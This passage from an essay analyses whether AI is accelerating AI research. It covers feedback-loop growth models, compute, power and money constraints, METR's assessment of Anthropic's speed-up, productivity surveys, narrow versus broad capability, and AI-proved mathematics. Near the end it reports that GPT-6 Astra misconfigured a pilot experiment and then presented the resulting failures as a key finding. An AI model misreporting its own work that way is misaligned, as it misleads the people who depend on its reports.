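The original proof of this condition contained an error, but correcting it did not change the condition. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* that the economist Phil Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. In December 2025, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced a proof that Jones considered more elegant.

### Weak loops that accelerate together

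The example has only one kind of technology, and its returns to research are as poor as those of the economy as a whole. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) replaces this single technology with a network of sectors, such as AI software and computing hardware, each with its own diminishing returns. Progress in one sector can make research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them.

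The strengths of all these links form a feedback matrix, a table of how much a gain in each sector eventually adds to every sector, including itself. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue is the factor by which gains multiply on each trip around the network, once the proportions between the sectors have settled. Growth becomes explosive if this factor is above 1. If software is the only sector and AI does all the research, the factor is r.

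A small invented case shows how the links work:

| | From a 1% gain in software | From a 1% gain in chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added to software | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Added to chips | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Without the links between them, both loops fade. A 1% gain in software leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5% including the first 1%. With the links, the loops accelerate. A 1% gain in both sectors gives each of them 0.6% from its own loop and 0.5% from the other sector, or 1.1% altogether. The next gain is 1.21%, and each later gain is 10% larger than the one before, because the dominant eigenvalue is 1.1.

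The links between software and chips raise the eigenvalue only if they run in both directions. If software helped chips but chips didn't help software, the eigenvalue would stay at 0.6, however strong the help was. With both links at 0.4, it would be exactly 1.

Early measurements of such a system could easily mislead. Suppose software alone improves by 1% at first. Its next gains are 0.6%, 0.61%, 0.67% and 0.73%, and they do not pass 1% until the eighth round. Someone who measured only the first step, from 1% to 0.6%, would conclude that the feedback was dying out. For the same reason, an r below 1 for software would rule out an explosion driven by software alone, but not one that also involves chips.

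### The 13% result and its weak links

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by Davidson and colleagues in World Commerce Review, also puts numbers into their condition, using only labour's present share of the economy, the diminishing returns in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth. Hardware research matters most, because its returns have diminished much more slowly than in other sectors. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors.

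The figure of 13% seems surprisingly low, since machines have taken over far more than that in the past, as they did in farming, without setting off an explosion. In the simple version of the model, automated tasks keep their share of total spending however cheap they become. But when machines made food cheaper, people spent a smaller share of their income on it and more on work that machines couldn't yet do.

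Aghion and colleagues suggested in 2017 that growth may depend less on what we are good at than on what is essential but hard to improve. Charles Jones has since pursued this idea with Chris Tonetti, another Stanford economist. They estimate that automation accounts for about half of past economic growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), but argue that hard-to-improve "weak links" will limit any explosion in growth.

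Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI keeps automating tasks fast enough. In the earlier model of equally long tasks, the limit on the speed-up doubles each year only if the share of work left to people halves each year. That requires much more than automating 5% of the tasks outside software once. The six-year forecast therefore depends on the assumption that tasks in factories and laboratories are easy to substitute or that AI will keep automating them quickly.

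### Chips, electricity and money in 2026

The supply of AI chips is growing very fast, but there is no sign yet that its growth is accelerating. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but this could be chance or a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

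Most of the recent growth in computing power comes from higher spending. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that computing per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, or grows roughly 1.3-fold a year. Higher spending must account for the remaining 1.9-fold a year. The latest chips continue the old trend in computing per dollar, so any help that AI already gives to chip designers has not visibly changed the pace. Lowering the precision of calculations, an easy source of gains, has nearly run out, because chips now do AI calculations with numbers of only 4 or 8 bits instead of 32.

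The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as usually measured grew 2.6-fold. The usual measure leaves out memory and communication between chips, which running agents depends on heavily.

Memory is also in short supply. In late 2025, high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, was perhaps the tightest limit on production. The companies that make it also supply phones, cars and games consoles, and AI demand raised prices in all of these industries. Silicon was easier to get. AI chips used a fairly small share of the most advanced manufacturing capacity, so Epoch AI thinks AI chip designers could get more by outbidding other customers. But by March 2026, Chiam and colleagues were reporting a shortage of TSMC's most sought-after silicon wafers.

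Outbidding other customers for factory capacity works only while they still have some to give up. If AI chips take a tenth of the capacity and demand for them doubles every year, they will take all of it in a little over three years. After that, AI chip production can grow only as fast as the industry builds factories. Epoch AI estimates that even in a working factory, finished AI chips come about 16 weeks after the wafers are supplied.

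Electricity supply imposes a similar limit. By late 2025, AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State at its peak. The record for a single data centre has recently doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but if computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, the electricity it needs still grows 1.8-fold. At that rate, 30 gigawatts would become about 550 gigawatts in five years, more than the United States now uses on average.

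Money would run short even sooner. If Anthropic's spending on computing keeps growing fourfold a year, it will rise from an annual rate of close to $40 billion to about $2.6 trillion in three years, or a twelfth of current US output. Revenue and investors can support such growth while AI companies are a small part of the economy. Later, their spending can grow only about as fast as the economy does, so the investment loop will slow unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

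That is the loop in Davidson and colleagues' model, but it would have to affect growth in the wider economy before the money runs out. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that power, capital or economic growth may constrain computing.

### Can a slow loop produce anything sudden?

Forethought thinks the delays make an extremely sudden explosion unlikely. In the small case with two loops, for example, suppose that improvements to software take effect after three months and improvements to chips take effect after two years. The delays do not change the eigenvalue, so the system still accelerates, but the gains take almost eight years to double. If both delays were three months, the gains would double in less than two years.

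The growth rate would then have begun to rise by itself, but too slowly to stand out from ordinary changes in spending.

AI might shorten the delays, however. In the small case, cutting the delay for chips from two years to six months reduces the doubling time of the gains to 2.7 years. Forethought describes three ways this could turn out:

- **Gradual.** Neither software nor chip technology accelerates without new factories. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–24, then speeds up until effective computing doubles within months or less.
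- **Bumpy.** Software improves rapidly by about a factor of a thousand and then slows down. The slower loops take over later.
- **Rapid.** Software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI finds much faster ways to make chips and factories before the software gains run out.

The hardware loops are sudden from the start only in the rapid scenario, which requires a large software explosion first. They could make such an explosion much bigger, but they don't explain well how it would begin.

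It is unclear how short the delays could get. Forethought points out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, within days. It concludes that effective computing might conceivably double every day, about 100 times as fast as now. But Forethought acknowledges that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. General-purpose chips may take much longer to make. If the delays have any minimum, Ord's theorem also rules out growth to infinity at a finite date.

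AI progress could jump suddenly even if chip production expands slowly, because companies can quickly buy or rent chips that already exist. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and the leading AI companies use less than half of it. A company with AI researchers good enough to justify the cost could get many more chips without waiting for a new factory. Its research would speed up at once, but it could expand this way only until it had used up the existing stock.

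Outsiders would have a better chance of seeing a hardware explosion coming than a software one. A better algorithm can stay secret inside one company, but a chip factory needs suppliers in several countries, and a large data centre is visible from space. Epoch AI already tracks 86 data centre sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Governments in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could each slow the expansion by restricting part of the supply chain.

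## Has AI research already begun to accelerate?

AI research at Anthropic has probably begun to accelerate. Outsiders can't easily see how fast a company's research is going, but in 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its progress. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. The evidence for other companies is weaker, and the pace can double even if the feedback from better AI to faster research is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

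### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, a team equivalent to two to three full-time employees held roughly 15 interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

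The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A straight line on this scale already means exponential progress, and METR found that the line had become steeper. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that replots METR's graph, puts the new trend at about 29 points a year. That makes the old one about 15.

| What METR estimated | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
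| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. The figures in the second row come from different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the test tasks, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

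METR suggested that the figure in the third row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. It may also be lower because other companies sped up less. Whatever the reason, 1.4 is a better guide than 1.9 to the industry as a whole.

Brinsa adds that Anthropic went through a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger. The tests are also a problem, because they consist of well-specified tasks and the models now solve so many of them that the scores are less informative. METR's *Notes* lists a separate result in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed a standard coding test. This shows that scores overstate how useful the models are, but it is weaker evidence against the acceleration. If the same share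 of fixes had been unusable in both periods, the ratio between the two rates of improvement would not change.

The overall judgement in the last row also rests on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outside economists would need the estimates of algorithmic progress to calculate the returns to research.

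METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed the redactions, which makes its judgement more credible than a company's own announcement. But the METR team was not unanimous. METR also did not test Anthropic's unreleased models itself, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

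Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In its August risk report, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic called a factor of 2 plausible in a private version of the report, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version. The two versions were therefore close in substance but gave rather different impressions.

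### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

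The 80% applies to the increase in pace. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and everything else 0.2. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used when they moved their forecasts forward. If the true pace is 1.4, the same share implies a factor of only about 1.3.

Separating these causes is hard even with good data. METR (2026) warned in July that researchers cannot tell how much AI contributed to a rising capability trend without estimating what all the other inputs contributed. Public examples of AI improving algorithms are not enough to measure AI's contribution, because people mostly report the successes.

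The interviews at least give a plausible mechanism. One researcher said that turning an idea into working code used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that people now tried far more ideas with AI's help. According to Bot Mutiny, AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life". So far, then, the acceleration mostly comes from people doing research with better tools, which is how Christiano expected it to start.

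Many informed people had expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz is surprised that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its findings.

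### What the AI companies count

AI companies publish much larger numbers, but these mostly describe what their staff do. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

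The figure is still somewhat informative. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code implies that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive. The type of formula that Forethought uses gives similar results. If code and everything else have equal weight in an engineer's output, eight times the code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If code has a weight of one third, output doubles. The result depends heavily on this weight, which nobody has measured.

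More code also has to be reviewed, and Anthropic found that human review had become a bottleneck. Its staff were also producing far more ideas than the company could pursue. Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were presumably useful, but counting them as four years saved is misleading, because the company would not have spent four years of an engineer's time on them.

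A second kind of evidence concerns research decisions. Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments from real work in which a person had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the person's choice in 51% of cases for the best model from November 2025, and in 64% for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

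The human choice was known to be poor at these moments. At 127 others, where the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose poorly in one decision out of ten, the judge would prefer the suggestions of a model with these scores about 24% of the time overall. The improvement over five months is more interesting than the 64%, since all the models faced the same moments.

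Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project, on how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best result the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The feedback loop depends on that transfer, because a method has to work in the next model to improve it.

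OpenAI has reported a similar change. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. According to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work by mid-August. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

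Kahn describes the 3.1 workdays as research output, but OpenAI calls them "effort", and a day that an agent spends on a failed approach also counts as a workday. The spending figures likewise measure research input, not output. At 250 working days a year, $600 a day comes to $150,000, so agents had become as expensive as many engineers.

That effort had uneven results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity.

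### Why faster researchers don't mean equally fast progress

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The developers knew their projects very well and the tools were much weaker than today's, so the measured slowdown is out of date. The gap between belief and measurement still matters because most evidence from inside AI companies depends on what staff believe.

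METR had difficulty repeating the trial with better tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that began in August 2025. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gained the most were probably the least willing, so the experiment was likely to underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long they had spent on each task.

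The remaining evidence comes from surveys. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 was the median answer of 130 people in its research teams, who compared working with Mythos Preview to working without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. If its staff overestimated the gain by the same ratio as the developers in METR's trial, the true figure would be about 2.7, though there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio.

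Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the claim more strictly. By its definition, a fourfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between its current situation and having no AI but technical staff who all did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay considers a speed-up that large very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, which gives another outside estimate, puts the engineering speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6 in the following months.

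Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic used an earlier survey of its staff to support the claim that its model posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) found that this survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Even an accurate estimate of how much faster researchers work would overstate how much faster research advances, because experiments still take time and chips, and extra effort brings diminishing returns. In Forethought's model, doubling research labour makes software progress 23% faster. The table applies that relationship to three estimates, including informal polls in October 2026 in which Anthropic's staff thought their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

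| Estimate | Speed-up of each person's work | Speed-up of software progress in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *My picture of the present in AI*, early 2026 | 1.6 | 1.15 |
| Anthropic's survey, March 2026 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's informal polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.1 |

METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji reactions, as very loose evidence. Still, someone can believe in both a twelvefold gain in personal speed and a doubled pace of progress without assuming that the company has wasted most of its new capacity. If software accounts for only half of all progress and training compute keeps growing as before, the last row implies an overall speed-up of about 1.6, close to METR's estimate of what AI contributed. The agreement is partly luck, since the polls could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

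### Longer tasks and more discoveries

Task length, the best-known public measure of AI progress, used to double every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, dates the start of faster growth to 2024 and notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise about twice as fast early that year.

The essay predicted that the fast period would end in 2026 or 2027. AI companies had recently found that they could improve models a great deal through reinforcement learning, and they could expand it very quickly because it initially took only a small share of their computing. Once it took a large share, it could grow only as fast as their total computing. In June 2026, Anthropic was still reporting a doubling time of about four months, so the slowdown had not clearly arrived.

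But the doubling time has not kept shrinking either. Anthropic gives the examples of a Claude model that managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, one that managed tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and one that managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. Task length doubled about four and a half times in the first year, or once every 2.7 months, and about three times in the second, or once every four months. Three models from one company can't establish a trend, but they don't support the idea that each doubling is coming sooner than the last.

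Further measurements may not settle the matter soon. METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours, because its tests contained too few longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Another approach is to count discoveries. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. This method doesn't rely on people's own estimates of their productivity, and it would reflect the effect of delays and failed experiments, which a count of code leaves out.

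Counting discoveries is also an imperfect measure, however, because discoveries differ widely in importance and their number can rise when people spend more on looking for them. If twice as much searching finds twice as many software flaws, finding a flaw has not become any easier. Mathematics and security also suit AI well because they have results that people can check quickly. Public records leave out the discoveries that matter most here, since AI companies keep their best training methods secret. A rise in public discoveries would therefore show that AI can speed up some research, but not how much it speeds up the research behind the next model.

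### A faster pace or an accelerating one

The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before, for reasons that had little to do with automated research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. After people found this better method, the scores rose in a nearly straight line, at about 14 points a year, rather than continuing to accelerate.

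METR's comparison starts in March 2024, so nearly all of its "earlier pace" comes after the first step. The rise since October 2025 is a second step. Two steps in two years can look like acceleration, but they may have different causes, and we can't predict from the first when a third will come.

The second rise might also be partly a one-time jump. Mythos Preview was the first of a new and larger family of models. Anthropic calculated that it was nearly six points above the company's earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, a later model from the older family, was only about one point above. If the old pace was 15 points a year, a six-point jump would make progress look 1.4 times as fast for one year, and the pace would return to 15 the next.

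Unreleased models are the main evidence against this explanation. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but the unreleased ones continue along the steeper line. METR also thought the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. In dprkay's version of the graph, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fit the data quite well. That seems a reasonable compromise, and it would still mean a substantial acceleration.

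But a weak feedback loop also produces a lasting change in pace. By the same calculation as for Naam's estimate, a loop with only 40% of the strength it needs to sustain itself would eventually make progress 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, times as fast, which is the speedup from AI that METR's central figures imply. A loop with half the required strength would double the pace. In both cases the pace would then level off unless the loop became stronger.

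The same observation fits a much stronger loop that has had less time to work. If each improvement led to another 1.1 times as large, the first two rounds would add up to 2.1. We can't tell these cases apart from METR's figures without knowing how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. An engineer can use a new model the day it becomes available inside the company, but an idea the model helps find may have to wait months for the next training run.

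Anthropic also did not hold its other inputs fixed, as a test for self-sustaining acceleration would require. Faster growth in those inputs could explain the steeper line, though steady growth could not, since the old line already included it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in staff, and the agents also run on chips that cost money. A company that doubles its pace by spending a hundred times as much on agents would need more chips to double it again. So even METR's 80% does not measure self-sustaining feedback or show that each new point on the capability index raises research effort by the roughly 15% that Cunningham and colleagues require.

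Combined figures for the industry can also mislead because their growth can speed up even when each company grows at a steady rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, observes that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose. Progress in capability records could speed up in the same way if a company that had always improved quickly overtook the others.

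There are some signs that the pace of progress at Anthropic is still rising. The estimated speed-up was at least 1.5 in the documents for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, about 1.7 in those for a later Haiku model, and 1.9 in METR's assessment. If progress had jumped to a new constant pace in October 2025, later models should have made the estimate more precise without steadily raising it. However, all three values fall within METR's interval, and the estimates are not based on the same models.

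METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was. If METR is right, Anthropic's pace could rise well above double during 2027 simply because AI takes over more of the work, even if the loop would level off once little was left to automate.

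## Do gains in AI research lead to superintelligence?

Superintelligence would have to outperform the best human at every cognitive task, but the growth equations describe only gains in algorithmic efficiency. A company could make its algorithms a million times more efficient and end up with AI that is brilliant at that work but still mediocre at other tasks, such as running a hospital ward.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

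Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad AI capability. Narrow capability is skill at improving algorithms, and broad capability is skill at the much wider range of work that matters to the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so their condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not include broad capability. Narrow capability can therefore accelerate while broad capability lags behind.

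How far it lags depends on the pass-through, which is the percentage rise in broad capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%:

growth of broad capability = growth of algorithmic efficiency × pass-through

If the pass-through is constant, broad capability accelerates whenever algorithmic progress does, but if the pass-through falls fast enough, broad capability can slow down during an explosion. In the invented example below, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last and adds 8 points of narrow capability on a scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first doubling also adds 8 points of broad capability, but each later doubling adds half as many as the one before.

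| Doubling of efficiency | Months it takes | Narrow capability, points per year | Broad capability, points per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| Third | 4 | 24 | 6 |
| Fourth | 3 | 32 | 4 |

A shortage of data could reduce the pass-through. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so more computing may be enough to make AI superhuman at improving algorithms, but it may not be enough in fields with little training data. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their split is too clean. They think a narrow acceleration would probably cover most tasks that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, so it would affect the economy, but very unevenly.

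Their best guess from existing data is that the pass-through is not falling. Each doubling of training compute has added about the same number of index points over many orders of magnitude, and they assume that better algorithms work like extra compute. But the index combines benchmarks, whose designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade. We would expect steady gains on such tasks whether or not broad capability was keeping up.

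### How a growth spurt ends

AI's skills are also uneven within AI research. As in the earlier example of a training process with two steps, AI may be able to improve only one of them. Cunningham and colleagues write this as

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps. Since 1/A is the total computing needed, the equation adds up the computing for each step. Suppose each step needs 50 units at first and AI can improve only the second.

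The feedback weakens as the second step becomes more efficient. At first, making that step 1% more efficient makes the whole process about 0.5% more efficient. After a tenfold gain in the step's efficiency, another 1% improves the whole process by only about 0.09%.

Suppose a process uses 100 units of computing, split equally between two steps, and AI can improve only the second. If AI could improve both, the feedback loop would be three times as strong as it needs to be for progress to accelerate. With only the second step improving, the loop starts at 1.5 times the required strength, so progress on that step accelerates. Once that step is twice as efficient, it uses 25 of the remaining 75 units, and the loop is only just strong enough. Progress on the step therefore starts to slow after AI has saved a quarter of the computing.

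A spurt could go much further if AI could improve nearly all of the process. If the step that AI can't improve used only 1% of the computing at the start, the same loop would keep accelerating until the whole process was about 67 times as efficient. The size of a spurt therefore depends heavily on the step that AI can't improve, even if that step uses little of the computing at first.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making finished models run faster or getting better answers out of them, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment on a task that is cheap to check. METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script,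 which gives an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain, but it comes from a single task scored by how fast the script runs.

### Scores that reach infinity

Even a score that grows to infinity might not mean superintelligence, depending on what it measures. Ord gives the example of mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of reliability.

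Suppose AI gets 10% of one kind of task wrong, and its error rate falls by one percentage point a month. It fails one task in 10 at the start, one in 20 after five months, one in 40 after seven and a half, and one in 80 after eight and three-quarters. The number of tasks per failure doubles in half the time of the previous doubling, as in Solomonoff's example, and becomes infinite after ten months. Yet AI has only stopped making mistakes at one kind of task, and its share of correct answers has risen in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

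Physicists call this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, meaning it comes from the choice of measure. An early description of black holes had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that nothing becomes infinite there.

Ord thinks METR's task length is somewhat like mean time between failures. An infinite task length would mean that AI could do the kind of computer work in METR's tests indefinitely with perfect reliability. Such an AI might still be unable to learn on the job, learn from a few examples or have original ideas. So if task length doubled faster and faster, that alone would be weak evidence that superintelligence was near.

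Effective compute, the quantity that most models of an intelligence explosion use, has the same problem. Ord points out that even unlimited effective compute might not make today's AI designs good at everything, because performance may level off on tasks whose answers no program can check.

Researchers disagree about what to measure instead. Chollet has argued that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, not the number of skills a system already has. By that standard, a model that mastered every existing benchmark might not be very intelligent if it needed enormous amounts of practice to do so.

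### Where an explosion might stop

According to Ord, discussions of recursive self-improvement sometimes assume that an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. He lists six possible ceilings, of which only the last is a limit of intelligence itself:

- The AI that starts the process may have weaknesses that stall it before it reaches any other limit.
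- The available training data, including what AI could collect during the explosion, may say too little about many fields. Knowledge that people can't easily put into words is especially scarce.
- Even the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than a different kind of algorithm using the same computing.
- Even the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
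- The solar system has only one star's worth of resources, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world. It could still lose a game that was stacked against it, and some chaotic systems might be impossible to predict.

The limits of physics and of intelligence are probably so far above human ability that they make little difference to whether superintelligence arrives. A shortage of data could make a big difference, and could hold AI back in one field while progress continued in others. Intelligence explosions could also end at different levels. For example, a company that found a better kind of algorithm could go well beyond the point where neural networks had stopped improving.

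### The wave of mathematical proofs

In mathematics, AI has already far exceeded most people's expectations. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI, alone or working with people, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

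*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 results OpenAI released on 6 October fully solve the problem they address, and another 27% solve special cases. Ninety of the results address problems on an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems. Only 21% are counterexamples, so AI is doing much more than searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

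The proofs also contain more than routine calculation. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment from the mathematician Roman Sauer, whose earlier work used a trick to connect two distant areas of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the same trick to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". Much AI research consists of finding new uses for existing ideas, as the model did here, so the example counts in favour of a strong feedback loop.

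But failed attempts are unusually cheap in mathematics. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it produced results for only about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost the same, each success cost about $1,000 to $11,000, which is cheap for a research result. The same success rate would be unaffordable in a field where every attempt needed a large training run or a clinical trial.

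So far, the effects outside mathematics are small. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in October that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout engineering, but the saving is too small to matter in practice. He has no doubt that some of the ideas will prove useful once people understand them, and adds that AI could also be what understands and applies them. For now, this looks very much like the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

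### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Results differ on less tidy work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the top two on its capabilities index.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give scores for an earlier round in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would use to judge an employee's work, which still counted as failure. The models may have met the easier requirements, and a person would have had to find and fix every remaining mistake. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. In research, they could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable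 experiments.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas a careful researcher would have noticed the faulty set-up.

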